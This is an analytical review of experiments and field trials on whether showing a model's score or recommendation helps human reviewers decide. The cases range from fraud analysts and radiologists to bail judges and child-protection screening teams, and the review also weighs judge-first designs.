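Nobody seems to have tested showing fraud analysts a yes or no, but two experiments compared showing them the exact score with showing no score. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts review real payments made in November 2019 to the online merchant whose review band runs from 500 to 617. All the payments scored within that band, and the researchers selected them so that about half were fraudulent.

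The analysts judged 200 payments from the details alone, then 200 with the score as well. They judged another 900 with the score and one of three kinds of explanation, each listing the facts that had most affected the score.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using payments they hadn't seen before, 500 for each display. This time 15% were fraudulent, the real rate in the band. Analysts could also refer a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers counted each referred payment as a correct decision and added ten minutes to its time.

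| | Details only | Details and score | Details, score and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study (half fraudulent)** | | | |
| Accuracy | 62.0% | 51.0% | 56.5% to 59.7% |
| Fraud caught | 36% | 25% | 26% to 31% |
| Honest payments declined | 16% | 20% | 10% to 13% |
| Seconds per payment | 59.5 | 44.6 | 43.0 to 50.3 |
| **Second study (15% fraudulent)** | | | |
| Accuracy | 76.6% | 82.2% | 80.9% to 83.2% |
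| Fraud caught | 49% | 49% | 38% to 41% |
| Honest payments declined | 19% | 12% | 8% to 12% |
| Passed to a senior analyst | 5.9% | 2.2% | 2.6% to 3.2% |
| Seconds per payment | 79.2 | 51.3 | 57.7 to 67.3 |
| Revenue lost through errors | 9.5% | 8.9% | 9.7% to 11.6% |

Accuracy is a poor measure in the second study because an analyst who approved every payment would have caught no fraud but still been right 85% of the time, more often than analysts were with any display.

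The last row accounts for the costs of the two errors. Amarasinghe and colleagues set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the payment. They set the cost of a wrongly declined sale at 0.8 times its value, because many honest customers pay another way and most come back. If all payments were the same size, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, so the analysts' reviews were worthwhile.

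By this measure, the score hardly mattered. The improvement from 9.5% to 8.9% could easily be chance. The score raised accuracy by almost 6 points, but only because analysts declined fewer honest payments. They caught no more fraud, and a missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a lost sale. The researchers tried many other cost values and never found a significant difference between displays.

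### How much time the score saved

In both studies, analysts worked faster with the score. In the second, average time per payment fell by 28 seconds, but most of this was senior analysts' time, which the researchers assumed to be ten minutes per payment and did not measure. Analysts passed 5.9% of payments to senior analysts without the score and 2.2% with it, which adds 35 and 13 seconds to the respective averages. Excluding that time, analysts spent about 44 seconds per payment without the score and 38 with it.

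They therefore saved about 6 seconds, or 13%, of their own time. In the first study, where they couldn't pass payments on, they saved 15 seconds, or 25%. The merchant would also save some of the senior analysts' time, but how much depends on the ten-minute figure, which is an estimate based on conversations with the analysts.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals in the data as the analysts do. If so, the analysts learn little from the score that they wouldn't have worked out themselves, but they can decide sooner. The score also made them more confident. They said they were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score and 12% without it, though they caught the same share of the fraud either way.

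In the second study, explanations used up some of the time that the score had saved, without improving analysts' decisions. The researchers also tried fake explanations, some listing facts picked at random and others listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. Analysts noticed that these were worse, but decided about as well with them as with the real ones. Both teams always showed explanations together with the score, so we can't tell from their results whether evidence alone would help fraud analysts as it helped some fact-checkers.

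### Why the two studies conflict

The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the second. The different shares of fraud explain only part of this gap. If 15% of the payments in the first study had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught fraud and declined honest payments at the same rates as before, they would have been right 77% of the time without the score and 72% with it. The 77% nearly matches the second study's 76.6%, so the remaining difference lies in what analysts did once they could see the score.

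Selecting the payments may have changed that too. In the merchant's real queue, most payments in the review band are honest. An analyst who has learned this from experience might see a score of 550 and feel safe approving the payment, even though it was as likely to be fraudulent as not in the first study's sample. This would explain why analysts caught less fraud with the score. It doesn't explain why they also declined more honest payments, but that increase was small enough to be chance.

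Chance could account for much of the rest. At a 15% fraud rate, the first study's loss shrinks to 5 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Even the original 11-point drop (p = 0.08) only just passed the researchers' lenient test, which allowed a 10% risk of finding an effect where there was none.

The same three analysts took part both times, so differences in skill between groups can't explain the results. But having only three analysts weakened both experiments. The researchers couldn't give different displays to different groups, so everyone worked without the score first and with it later. Improvement with practice would therefore make the score look helpful, while fatigue or carelessness would make it look harmful. A change in one person's habits would affect a third of the decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues got the same results after adjusting for lasting differences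 between the analysts, but that adjustment can't account for changes over time. The true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

One result in the first study hints that anchoring was not the main problem. The three analysts had roughly two dozen payments in common at each stage, and any two of them agreed 77% of the time without the score but only 63% with it. If the score had pulled them towards the same answer, they should have agreed more often when they saw it. With so few payments, though, the drop could be chance.

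The second study is the better guide to the merchant's daily work because it used the real fraud rate and more payments, and let analysts decline to decide on payments they were unsure about. It supports showing the score if speed matters, and gives no sign that doing so costs money.

A company with more analysts could run a much stronger test by randomly assigning each one to see the score, a yes or no, or neither for several weeks. The yes or no would need a threshold that reflects the cost of errors. With the costs above, declining a payment costs less on average than approving it when the chance of fraud exceeds 21% (0.8 ÷ 3.8), so the company would first have to find out which score corresponds to that chance.

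## Judging first and seeing the model's answer afterwards

In judge-first review, an analyst sees the model's score only after recording an answer, whereas the merchant's three fraud analysts either saw it from the start or never saw it. For the laptop payment, an analyst checks the order and the card's history, then records a decision or, better, a probability of fraud. The software saves this answer and then displays the score of 0.55. The analyst can keep or change the first answer, and the software saves the final answer too.

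The software has to lock the first answer, or analysts could edit it after seeing the score. It also has to hide anything that reveals the score early, such as the payment's place in a queue sorted by score.

### What two saved answers make possible

If a company records an analyst's answers before and after seeing the score, it can see how the score changed each decision. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of fraud at 30%, sees a model score of 0.55 and settles on 45%. One such change means little, but over several hundred payments with known outcomes, the company can count how many wrong decisions analysts corrected after seeing the score and how many right ones they changed to wrong. These counts give the company the gain and the loss in the break-even formula, both measured on the same analysts and payments.

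Some of the changes would have happened anyway, because people sometimes change their minds when they look at a case again. To allow for this, the company could ask analysts to reconsider a random tenth of payments before any score appears.

A model can influence reviewers' judgments without changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations made no clear difference to accuracy, but people who saw them needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. A score could similarly lead fraud analysts to decline more honest customers and miss less fraud, with no change in their overall accuracy. Comparing analysts' answers from before and after they see the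 score would reveal this shift.

First answers are also independent labels, meaning the model hasn't influenced them. Companies often use reviewers' decisions to measure a model's accuracy and to train the next version. Suppose a model is wrong on 45 of 100 escalated payments, and analysts would catch all 45 errors working blind but accept 15 of them when they see the model's answer. The company would then record only 30 errors and measure the model's accuracy as 70% instead of 55%. Training the next model on those decisions would teach it 15 of the old model's mistakes.

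The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on grading language model output, warns against this kind of feedback. It also points out that blind grading is slow and that people who grade long answers alone often interpret the criteria differently. An independent label can still be wrong, so a company that relies on reviewers' first answers should have two people judge some of the same cases.

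### Pathologists and tumour cells

Pathologists often estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because genetic tests need a minimum percentage to be reliable. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology staff made this estimate for 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. Like a judge-first system, the experiment produced two answers from each person for every image, although a judge-first system would show the AI's estimate straight after the first answer.

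The researchers measured the weight that people put on the AI's advice as

weight = distance between the two human estimates ÷ (that distance + distance from the final estimate to the AI's)

Someone who first says 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and moves to 40% has a weight of 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person didn't move, and 1 means they adopted the AI's figure. The average was 0.51. Participants had only 10 seconds for half the images. Their average weight was 0.54 for those images and 0.48 when they had no time limit, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

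The paper interprets these figures as moderate anchoring that grows stronger under time pressure. But the measure counts movement in either direction, so someone who goes from 30% to 20%, away from the AI's 50%, still has a weight of 0.25. People also rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart, and no group made its second estimates without the AI, so some of the 0.51 is ordinary inconsistency.

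The researchers also fitted a statistical model, which gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and the person's first estimate 0.55. But the 0.44 doesn't isolate the AI's influence, because a careful second estimate would tend to resemble the AI's even if the person had never seen it. Both depend on the number of tumour cells in the image.

Relying more on the AI under time pressure may also have been sensible, because participants' own estimates were less accurate when they were hurried. Without the AI, their estimates were off by an average of 15.3 percentage points when they had 10 seconds and 13.6 when they had unlimited time.

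The AI reduced participants' average error from about 14.4 points to 12.0. But a pathologist often needs to know only whether a sample is above or below a threshold, which is 25% for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of this threshold, which was wrong in 38 cases and right in 29. The difference could easily be chance, but the AI's help with the percentages evidently didn't improve the decisions that depended on them.

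### Veterinary radiologists and X-rays of dogs

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared judge-first review with showing the AI's output at once. The paper summarises earlier experiments with lay participants, in which judging first improved accuracy slightly or made no difference. In the new study, 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their findings first, then saw the output and could revise.

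The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and added a red flag if that figure was 60% or more. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged before seeing it. Comparing findings just below and just above the cut-off helps to separate the effect of the flag from the effect of the X-ray.

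| AI's confidence in the finding | Marked present, AI shown at once | Marked present, judged first |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65% (red flag) | 48% | 40% |

The AI's confidence is nearly the same in both rows, but radiologists who saw the flag from the start marked 28 percentage points more findings in the lower row. Those who judged first marked 15 points more, and they rarely changed an answer after seeing the AI's output, so the flagged findings were probably easier to see in the X-ray. The 13-point difference between the two groups is a reasonable estimate of how much more the flag influenced radiologists who saw it from the start.

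The order made little difference to accuracy. Radiologists were right on 91% of findings when they saw the AI's output from the start and 90% when they judged first, while the AI alone was right on 94%. On findings that radiologists normally agree about, seeing the output from the start raised their accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong.

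By the break-even formula, showing the AI's output at once is better than judging first if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. The AI easily met that standard on these ordinary X-rays. On escalated cases, where a model might be right 55% of the time, the same calculation implies that judging first would be better, but only by about 0.7 points. This is a rough guide at best, because with so few radiologists the 4-point loss could be due to chance.

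Judging first didn't seem to take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, though individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a difference of more than a minute. But radiologists who judged first liked the AI less. They said it was useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated its effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2. Several of these differences could be due to chance, but the group that judged first gave the AI the lower rating every time. Reviewers who resent the extra step may start clicking through it without thinking.

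Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they marked a finding that the AI hadn't flagged. They wanted one 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had judged first.

The design may have made revising unusually tedious. Radiologists had 33 answers per X-ray to reconsider, and the software had preset each one to "no". A fraud analyst with only one decision to reconsider might be more willing to revise it.

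### When the hidden opinion is a colleague's

Breast screening programmes have tested independent second opinions on a far larger scale. In Britain and much of Europe, two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and recall her for further tests if they see something suspicious. In some places, the second reader can see the first reader's decision.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compares open and blind second readings in the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second was more likely to recall her too if they could see that decision. The odds of recall were about 8% lower when the second reader was blind, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. Of the women recalled after a blind second reading, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% after an open one.

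The benefit probably came from the centres sending every disagreement to arbitration. If a second reader goes along with a mistaken recall, there is no disagreement, and the woman has to come back for tests she doesn't need. A blind reader is more likely to disagree, which gives an arbiter the chance to catch the mistake.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research in which blind readers recalled more women, not fewer, and also found more cancers. Both results could be correct, since independent readers may notice more suspicious features between them and arbitration then removes some of the false alarms. The English comparison is also weaker than its size suggests, because readings were not randomly assigned to be blind or open, and other differences between centres might explain part of the result. European guidelines make no recommendation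 on blinding, and British software lets second readers look up the first reader's decision.

Dutch breast screening has moved to blind reading. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes a plan to introduce it along with digital images, and to store each reader's score automatically so that the programme could monitor every radiologist. One southern region switched in 2015, according to *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management*.

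Arbitration would be much more expensive in a queue of uncertain cases. Suppose an analyst is right on 70% of escalated payments and the model on 55%, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 48% of the payments (0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.55), so a third person would have to review almost half the queue. The analyst would be right in about two thirds of these disagreements anyway. A company could save most of the cost by arbitrating only large payments, or only those the analyst was unsure about.

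### Wrong advice after a good first answer

Reviewers who judge first can change their decision after seeing the model's answer, whereas in breast screening only an arbiter can overrule the second reader's blind decision. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested how reliably reviewers keep a good first answer after seeing the model's.

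In one study, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI gave the correct answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group recorded their own judgment, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment first, then gave their own judgment on a new screen. The table shows how many people were right in the third case.

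| | Own judgment, AI's answer not on the screen | Decision with the AI's wrong answer on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 66% | 43% |
| Saw the AI's answer first | 37% | 34% |

Judging first produced much better initial answers, but most of this advantage disappeared once people saw the AI's mistake. The remaining difference between 43% and 34% could be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong answer, 10 of whom had judged first. Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and the AI's rating was always "high" or "low". The 67 people who were neither right nor in agreement with the AI must therefore have chosen "medium", including 32 of the 74 who had judged first. Far more people compromised in this way than agreed with the AI, although the New Hampshire essay describes the experiment as evidence of blind agreement.

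Compromising may have been reasonable. The AI had been right in both earlier cases and nobody had told participants how accurate it was, so they had some reason to become less certain when it contradicted them. The AI's correct answers also seemed to help. Of the people who saw its answer first, 63% judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used even clearer statements. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. People who had already seen its wrong answer gave judgments that were 9 or 10 points less accurate on a 100-point scale than those who hadn't. But with the AI's answer on the screen, about 30% of both groups decided all three cases correctly. When the AI was right, the order made no clear difference to judgments this time. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI for a second opinion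 after the person has decided, and having someone else settle disagreements.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had more success with making people think before they saw an AI's advice. Their analysis covered 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others, depending on the design, saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers combined the results of these three designs and found no significant differences between them.

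| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | AI shown at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

(The last row is calculated from the other two, given that the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals.) Delaying the suggestion made people more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. People chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time when the suggestion was delayed and 64% when they saw it at once. Even with the delay, they did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI.

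If the AI had been right on 55% of the meals, as a model might be in a review band, the same rates would give about 49% accuracy with the delayed designs, 44% with no AI and 43% with the suggestion shown at once. This supports judging first more strongly than the overall result does, although participants answered first in only one of the three designs.

People found the delayed designs less pleasant and rated them as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Those who said they enjoyed hard thinking seemed to benefit most, but they also trusted the delayed designs less and were less keen to use them. A 30-second wait also adds more than eight hours of staff time to every thousand cases, unless reviewers would have spent that time on the case anyway.

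### Do people cling to their first answer?

The participants in the courtroom experiment changed good answers too readily. The usual objection to judge-first review is that people may do the opposite, anchoring on their own first answer and defending it against good advice.

The veterinary radiologists' results seem to support this objection. Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the ones that differed from the AI's. At the end, they still disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings. Each finding was either present or absent, so one side was right in each disagreement. Since the AI was right on 94% of all findings and these radiologists on 90%, the AI must have been right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements.

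However, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start also disagreed with it on 9% of findings, even though they had no first answer to defend. Most of the disagreement therefore had other causes, such as distrust of the AI or confidence in their own reading. The answers counted as correct were the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial that tested whether reviewers stick to their first judgment. The researchers asked 108 computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, to review a fake paper. Half saw an animated chart of the paper's main result. The other half saw the chart frozen on its first frame, which made the result look much weaker. After the second group had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended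 to discover a technical fault, showed them the working chart and invited them to revise.

If people cling to their first answers, the revised scores should be lower than those from reviewers who saw the working chart all along.

| Average score | Frozen chart, first score | Same reviewers, revised score | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
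| Evidence for the conclusions (out of 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores came close to those of the other group, and Liu and colleagues found no significant sign that reviewers clung to their first scores. More than half of the reviewers who had seen the frozen chart changed no scores, but the others raised the averages enough to make up most or all of the difference. Someone may keep their first answer because the new information doesn't matter much to them, rather than out of stubbornness.

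The result for the overall score is weak. Scores varied so much that the margin of error on the final gap was about 0.6 points, more than the whole difference the frozen chart had made at the start, so the trial could easily have missed clinging of that size. The result for the evidence score, which the chart affected most directly, is more convincing. Unsure reviewers may also cling more. Among the 13 in each group who had little confidence in their review, revised overall scores averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for those who saw the working chart from the start. With so few people, this could be chance.

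The trial applies only partly to model scores. Its reviewers learned a new fact, that the paper's result was much stronger than they had thought, and a technical fault had caused their first impression. They also had no colleagues watching them change their minds. A fraud analyst who has declined a payment and then sees a score of 0.40 learns no specific fact about the order, and has to decide whether her own judgment was mistaken. A mistake of her own is probably harder to accept than a technical fault. Evidence, such as a note that the customer has used the new delivery address before, might therefore persuade her to revise her decision more easily than a score alone would. None of these experiments compared evidence with scores.

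In a narrow review band, an analyst who sticks to a first answer does little harm, because the score should seldom change the decision. The harm is greater in appeals and wide bands, where the score may be close to 0 or 1 and ignoring it wastes good information. In those cases, a company could use a formula to combine the analyst's first answer with the score instead of relying on the analyst to revise it.

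## Visible and hidden scores in courts, child protection and benefit fraud

Few of the experiments discussed so far changed what happened to anyone. Judges, social workers and benefit staff have also worked with and without visible scores on real cases, where a mistake can leave someone in jail or a child in danger. Most of them decided every case that came in, including those the model scored with high confidence, so the results cover the whole range of scores, not just the range sent for review.

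### A bail trial in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether the person can leave on a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) or must first deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age, criminal record and current charge to rate their risk of missing a court date and their risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

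*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Judges received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. In all cases, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could hear from the lawyers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls this the first randomised field trial of how risk assessments affect judges' decisions. Because the printout combined scores, a recommendation and evidence, the trial can't separate their effects.

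*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The percentages below come from its published counts.

| | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
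| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The rise in agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge followed the PSA more often both when it recommended cash bail and when it recommended against it, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

### Measuring accuracy when some outcomes are unknown

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. If a judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Similarly, a shop doesn't find out whether the payments its analysts decline were fraudulent.

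Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this problem by using the random assignment. On average, both groups contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which the researchers can count, or unnecessary cash bail. If the printout raises the share who get a signature bond and commit no new crime by one percentage point, it must lower the share who get unnecessary cash bail by one point. The researchers can therefore measure the change in unnecessary cash bail without knowing how common it is.

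The counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data show how this works.

| Share of all cases | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The middle row rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary cash bail fell by the same amount. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by 1.1 points. The judge's total errors therefore fell by a little under 2 points, but this simple calculation has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for differences between the cases, found no significant change in accuracy for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

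The method assumes that the printout affected arrested people only through the judge's decision. That is probably close to true, but the lawyers also saw the printout, and a defence lawyer could have used it to warn a client.

Comparing the judge with the PSA acting alone requires an extra step, because the PSA never decided a case. Where the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA also recommended it, the unknown outcomes cancel out in the comparison. Where the judge imposed cash bail but the PSA recommended a signature bond, the researchers calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had. Even in the best case, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. The rule from the wildlife experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a judge to gain from following the PSA more often.

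Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases where showing the printout would help most. Their best rule for preventing new crimes was to show it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the PSA had flagged a risk of violence. They estimated that this rule would reduce the judge's error rate by about 1 point compared with never showing the printout.

### Decisions changed but outcomes did not

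*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, covering the whole trial and a two-year follow-up. The largest reported shift in bond decisions was among people with a score of 5 for new crimes, who received signature bonds in 45% of cases with the printout and 58% without it. But the share of all people involved in a new crime before their case ended didn't differ significantly (28% with the printout and 27% without). Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

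Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well, since missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. Bail itself may also have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even a perfect score, shown or hidden, could have prevented little crime by changing bail decisions.

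Another weakness of the interim results is that one judge made all the decisions, with and without the printout. The judge may have learned from the printouts what to look for in the other cases, which would make the printout's effect look smaller than it was.

Dane County started printing the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, without waiting for the outcomes (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

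### Judges who decide from files

A companion trial in four Utah counties tested the same assessment on judges who make the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 people's first arrests during the study. The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA, while the Dane County judge was more lenient.

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
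|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, all cases | 18% | 24% |
| No cash bail when the PSA recommended release | 20% | 28% |
| No cash bail, then rearrested within two years (share of all cases) | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| No cash bail, not rearrested (share of all cases) | 16.1% | 20.6% |

The figures in this paragraph are calculated from the published proportions. By the same reasoning as in Dane County, showing the PSA reduced unnecessary cash bail by about 4.5 percentage points and increased releases followed by a rearrest by about 0.8 points. Roughly five people avoided unnecessary cash bail for each extra person released and rearrested. Showing the PSA was worthwhile if one such rearrest is less than about five times as bad as one unnecessary use of cash bail. The ratio is uncertain because the increase of 0.8 points has a margin of error of about 0.6.

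The published analysis uses more elaborate methods and also concludes that the answer depends on how the harms are weighed. The more harm cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing the PSA. In both places, judges moved towards the recommendation they saw, as lay participants did with the altered COMPAS scores. Whether this improved their decisions depended on how they decided without the recommendation.

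### Wrong scores on the Allegheny hotline

Child protection agencies must decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for most reports. For each child on a report, the tool's first version estimated the risk that a court would place the child in care and the risk that someone would report the child again. Staff saw the highest of these scores. If the placement score was 18 or more, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", and a hotline worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

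For more than a year, some of these scores were wrong because a software fault turned some facts about families into zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. The fault made it possible to study how staff responded to wrong scores, which an ethics board would be unlikely to approve as a deliberate experiment.

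Staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports before and after its introduction, but the reports they chose matched the recalculated scores better afterwards. The share of reports they investigated among those that should have received the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

Hotline staff also often departed from the displayed score. They investigated only 66% of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The hotline staff had evidently found signs of danger that the displayed score did not reflect.

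De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the staff's access to other information explains much of this. Staff heard the caller's account and could look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and newer staff might rely on the tool more.

The study doesn't show that staff recognised the errors. Someone who read the file and ignored the score would also have investigated more of the reports with falsely low scores. No group saw the same reports without a score, so we can't tell how much the wrong scores influenced decisions. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even though that share had risen when the tool arrived. This is hard to explain if the displayed score mattered a lot, but large errors were rare, so the study could have missed a real difference.

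A visible score also lets staff report suspected faults. In an evaluation published by Allegheny County (2019), 72% of hotline staff said scores occasionally seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said this happened a moderate amount of the time. The county later added a way to report scores that looked wrong, according to its Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

### Who sees the Allegheny score

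The same document states that hotline workers and their supervisors must generate the score before they decide whether to investigate. The investigators who visit families do not see it. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) confirms that investigators and supervisors "remained blind to the score" when they decided whether to open a case. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the county withheld the score to avoid biasing investigators who might visit the home.

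According to the county's summary, hiding the score from investigators also made the tool's effect easier to judge. After the tool was introduced, a larger share of investigated children needed help, meaning that the county opened a case or received another report within 60 days. If investigators had known that a family scored 19, they might have opened a case partly for that reason, which would have made the tool's prediction look correct. Because they didn't know the score, the county could treat the rise as a real change in which families the hotline selected.

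The arrangement shows the score to staff who must choose among thousands of reports and hides it from investigators, who can collect new evidence about one family. Allegheny County's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists hotline staff and supervisors as the tool's users but doesn't specify whether the score is still hidden from investigators.

### A trial with social work teams in Colorado

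The Allegheny comparisons rely on changes over time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial included 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The score went to teams of about five social workers who met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. The hotline workers who took the calls didn't use it.

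A team first heard the whole allegation read aloud. For half the families, a team member then looked up each child's score, which rated from 1 to 20 the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. For the rest, the screen showed no score. The team then discussed the case until everyone agreed. This procedure resembles judge-first review, except that nobody recorded a judgment before the score appeared.

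The score mostly summarised the family's history with the agency and didn't use the current allegation, which the team had just heard. Teams could look up most of that history themselves, so their information overlapped considerably with the score's.

Grimon and Mills measured harm through later hospital visits of kinds that often accompany abuse or neglect. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer injury admissions and were 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six kinds of visits. The evidence is moderately strong at best. The p-value was 0.046 for the index and 0.068 for injuries, and no single kind of visit showed a significant fall at the usual 5% level. They had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not the way of combining them. Scores were temporarily unavailable for 11% of children in the score group, and these children had outcomes similar to those without the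 tool, which supports the idea that the score made the difference.

The teams did not simply investigate more children with high scores. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and the link between score and investigation stayed almost flat. (An earlier version of the paper reported that it had weakened slightly. Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after finding that it came from 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings that never used the score.)

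The teams chose different children for other reasons. Investigators, who didn't see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children the teams sent them when the tool was available and 6% when it wasn't. Children the teams decided not to investigate also suffered less harm later when the score was available, though the evidence for this is weaker. With the score, teams mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time a little more often in their meeting notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized the past quickly, leaving teams more time to think about what had changed.

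Nearly all the reduction in harm occurred in difficult cases, the roughly half whose notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear". This doesn't necessarily contradict the radiologists' results, where uncertain scores made performance worse, because here the people were uncertain, but not necessarily the model. The largest reduction in harm seemed to be among children with the highest scores, and a team that can't decide gains more from a score of 19 than from one in the middle of the range.

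A second trial found improvement through a different mechanism. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial of 4,752 referrals in which child protection supervisors in Northampton County received scores. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, but some of that fall may be automatic, because a child who has left home is less likely to be reported for mistreatment there.

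Neither trial found that the score widened racial gaps. In Colorado it may have narrowed one. Among children with low scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children far more often than other children, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 Black children took part, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

### What benefit staff know about a flagged request

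Staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) who review requests for Universal Credit advances see no risk rating and don't know which requests the model flagged and which came from a random control group.

In its July 2025 fairness assessment, DWP counts a referral as correct if the reviewer refuses payment. The model's threefold advantage over random selection therefore depends on how reviewers treat the cases selected by each method.

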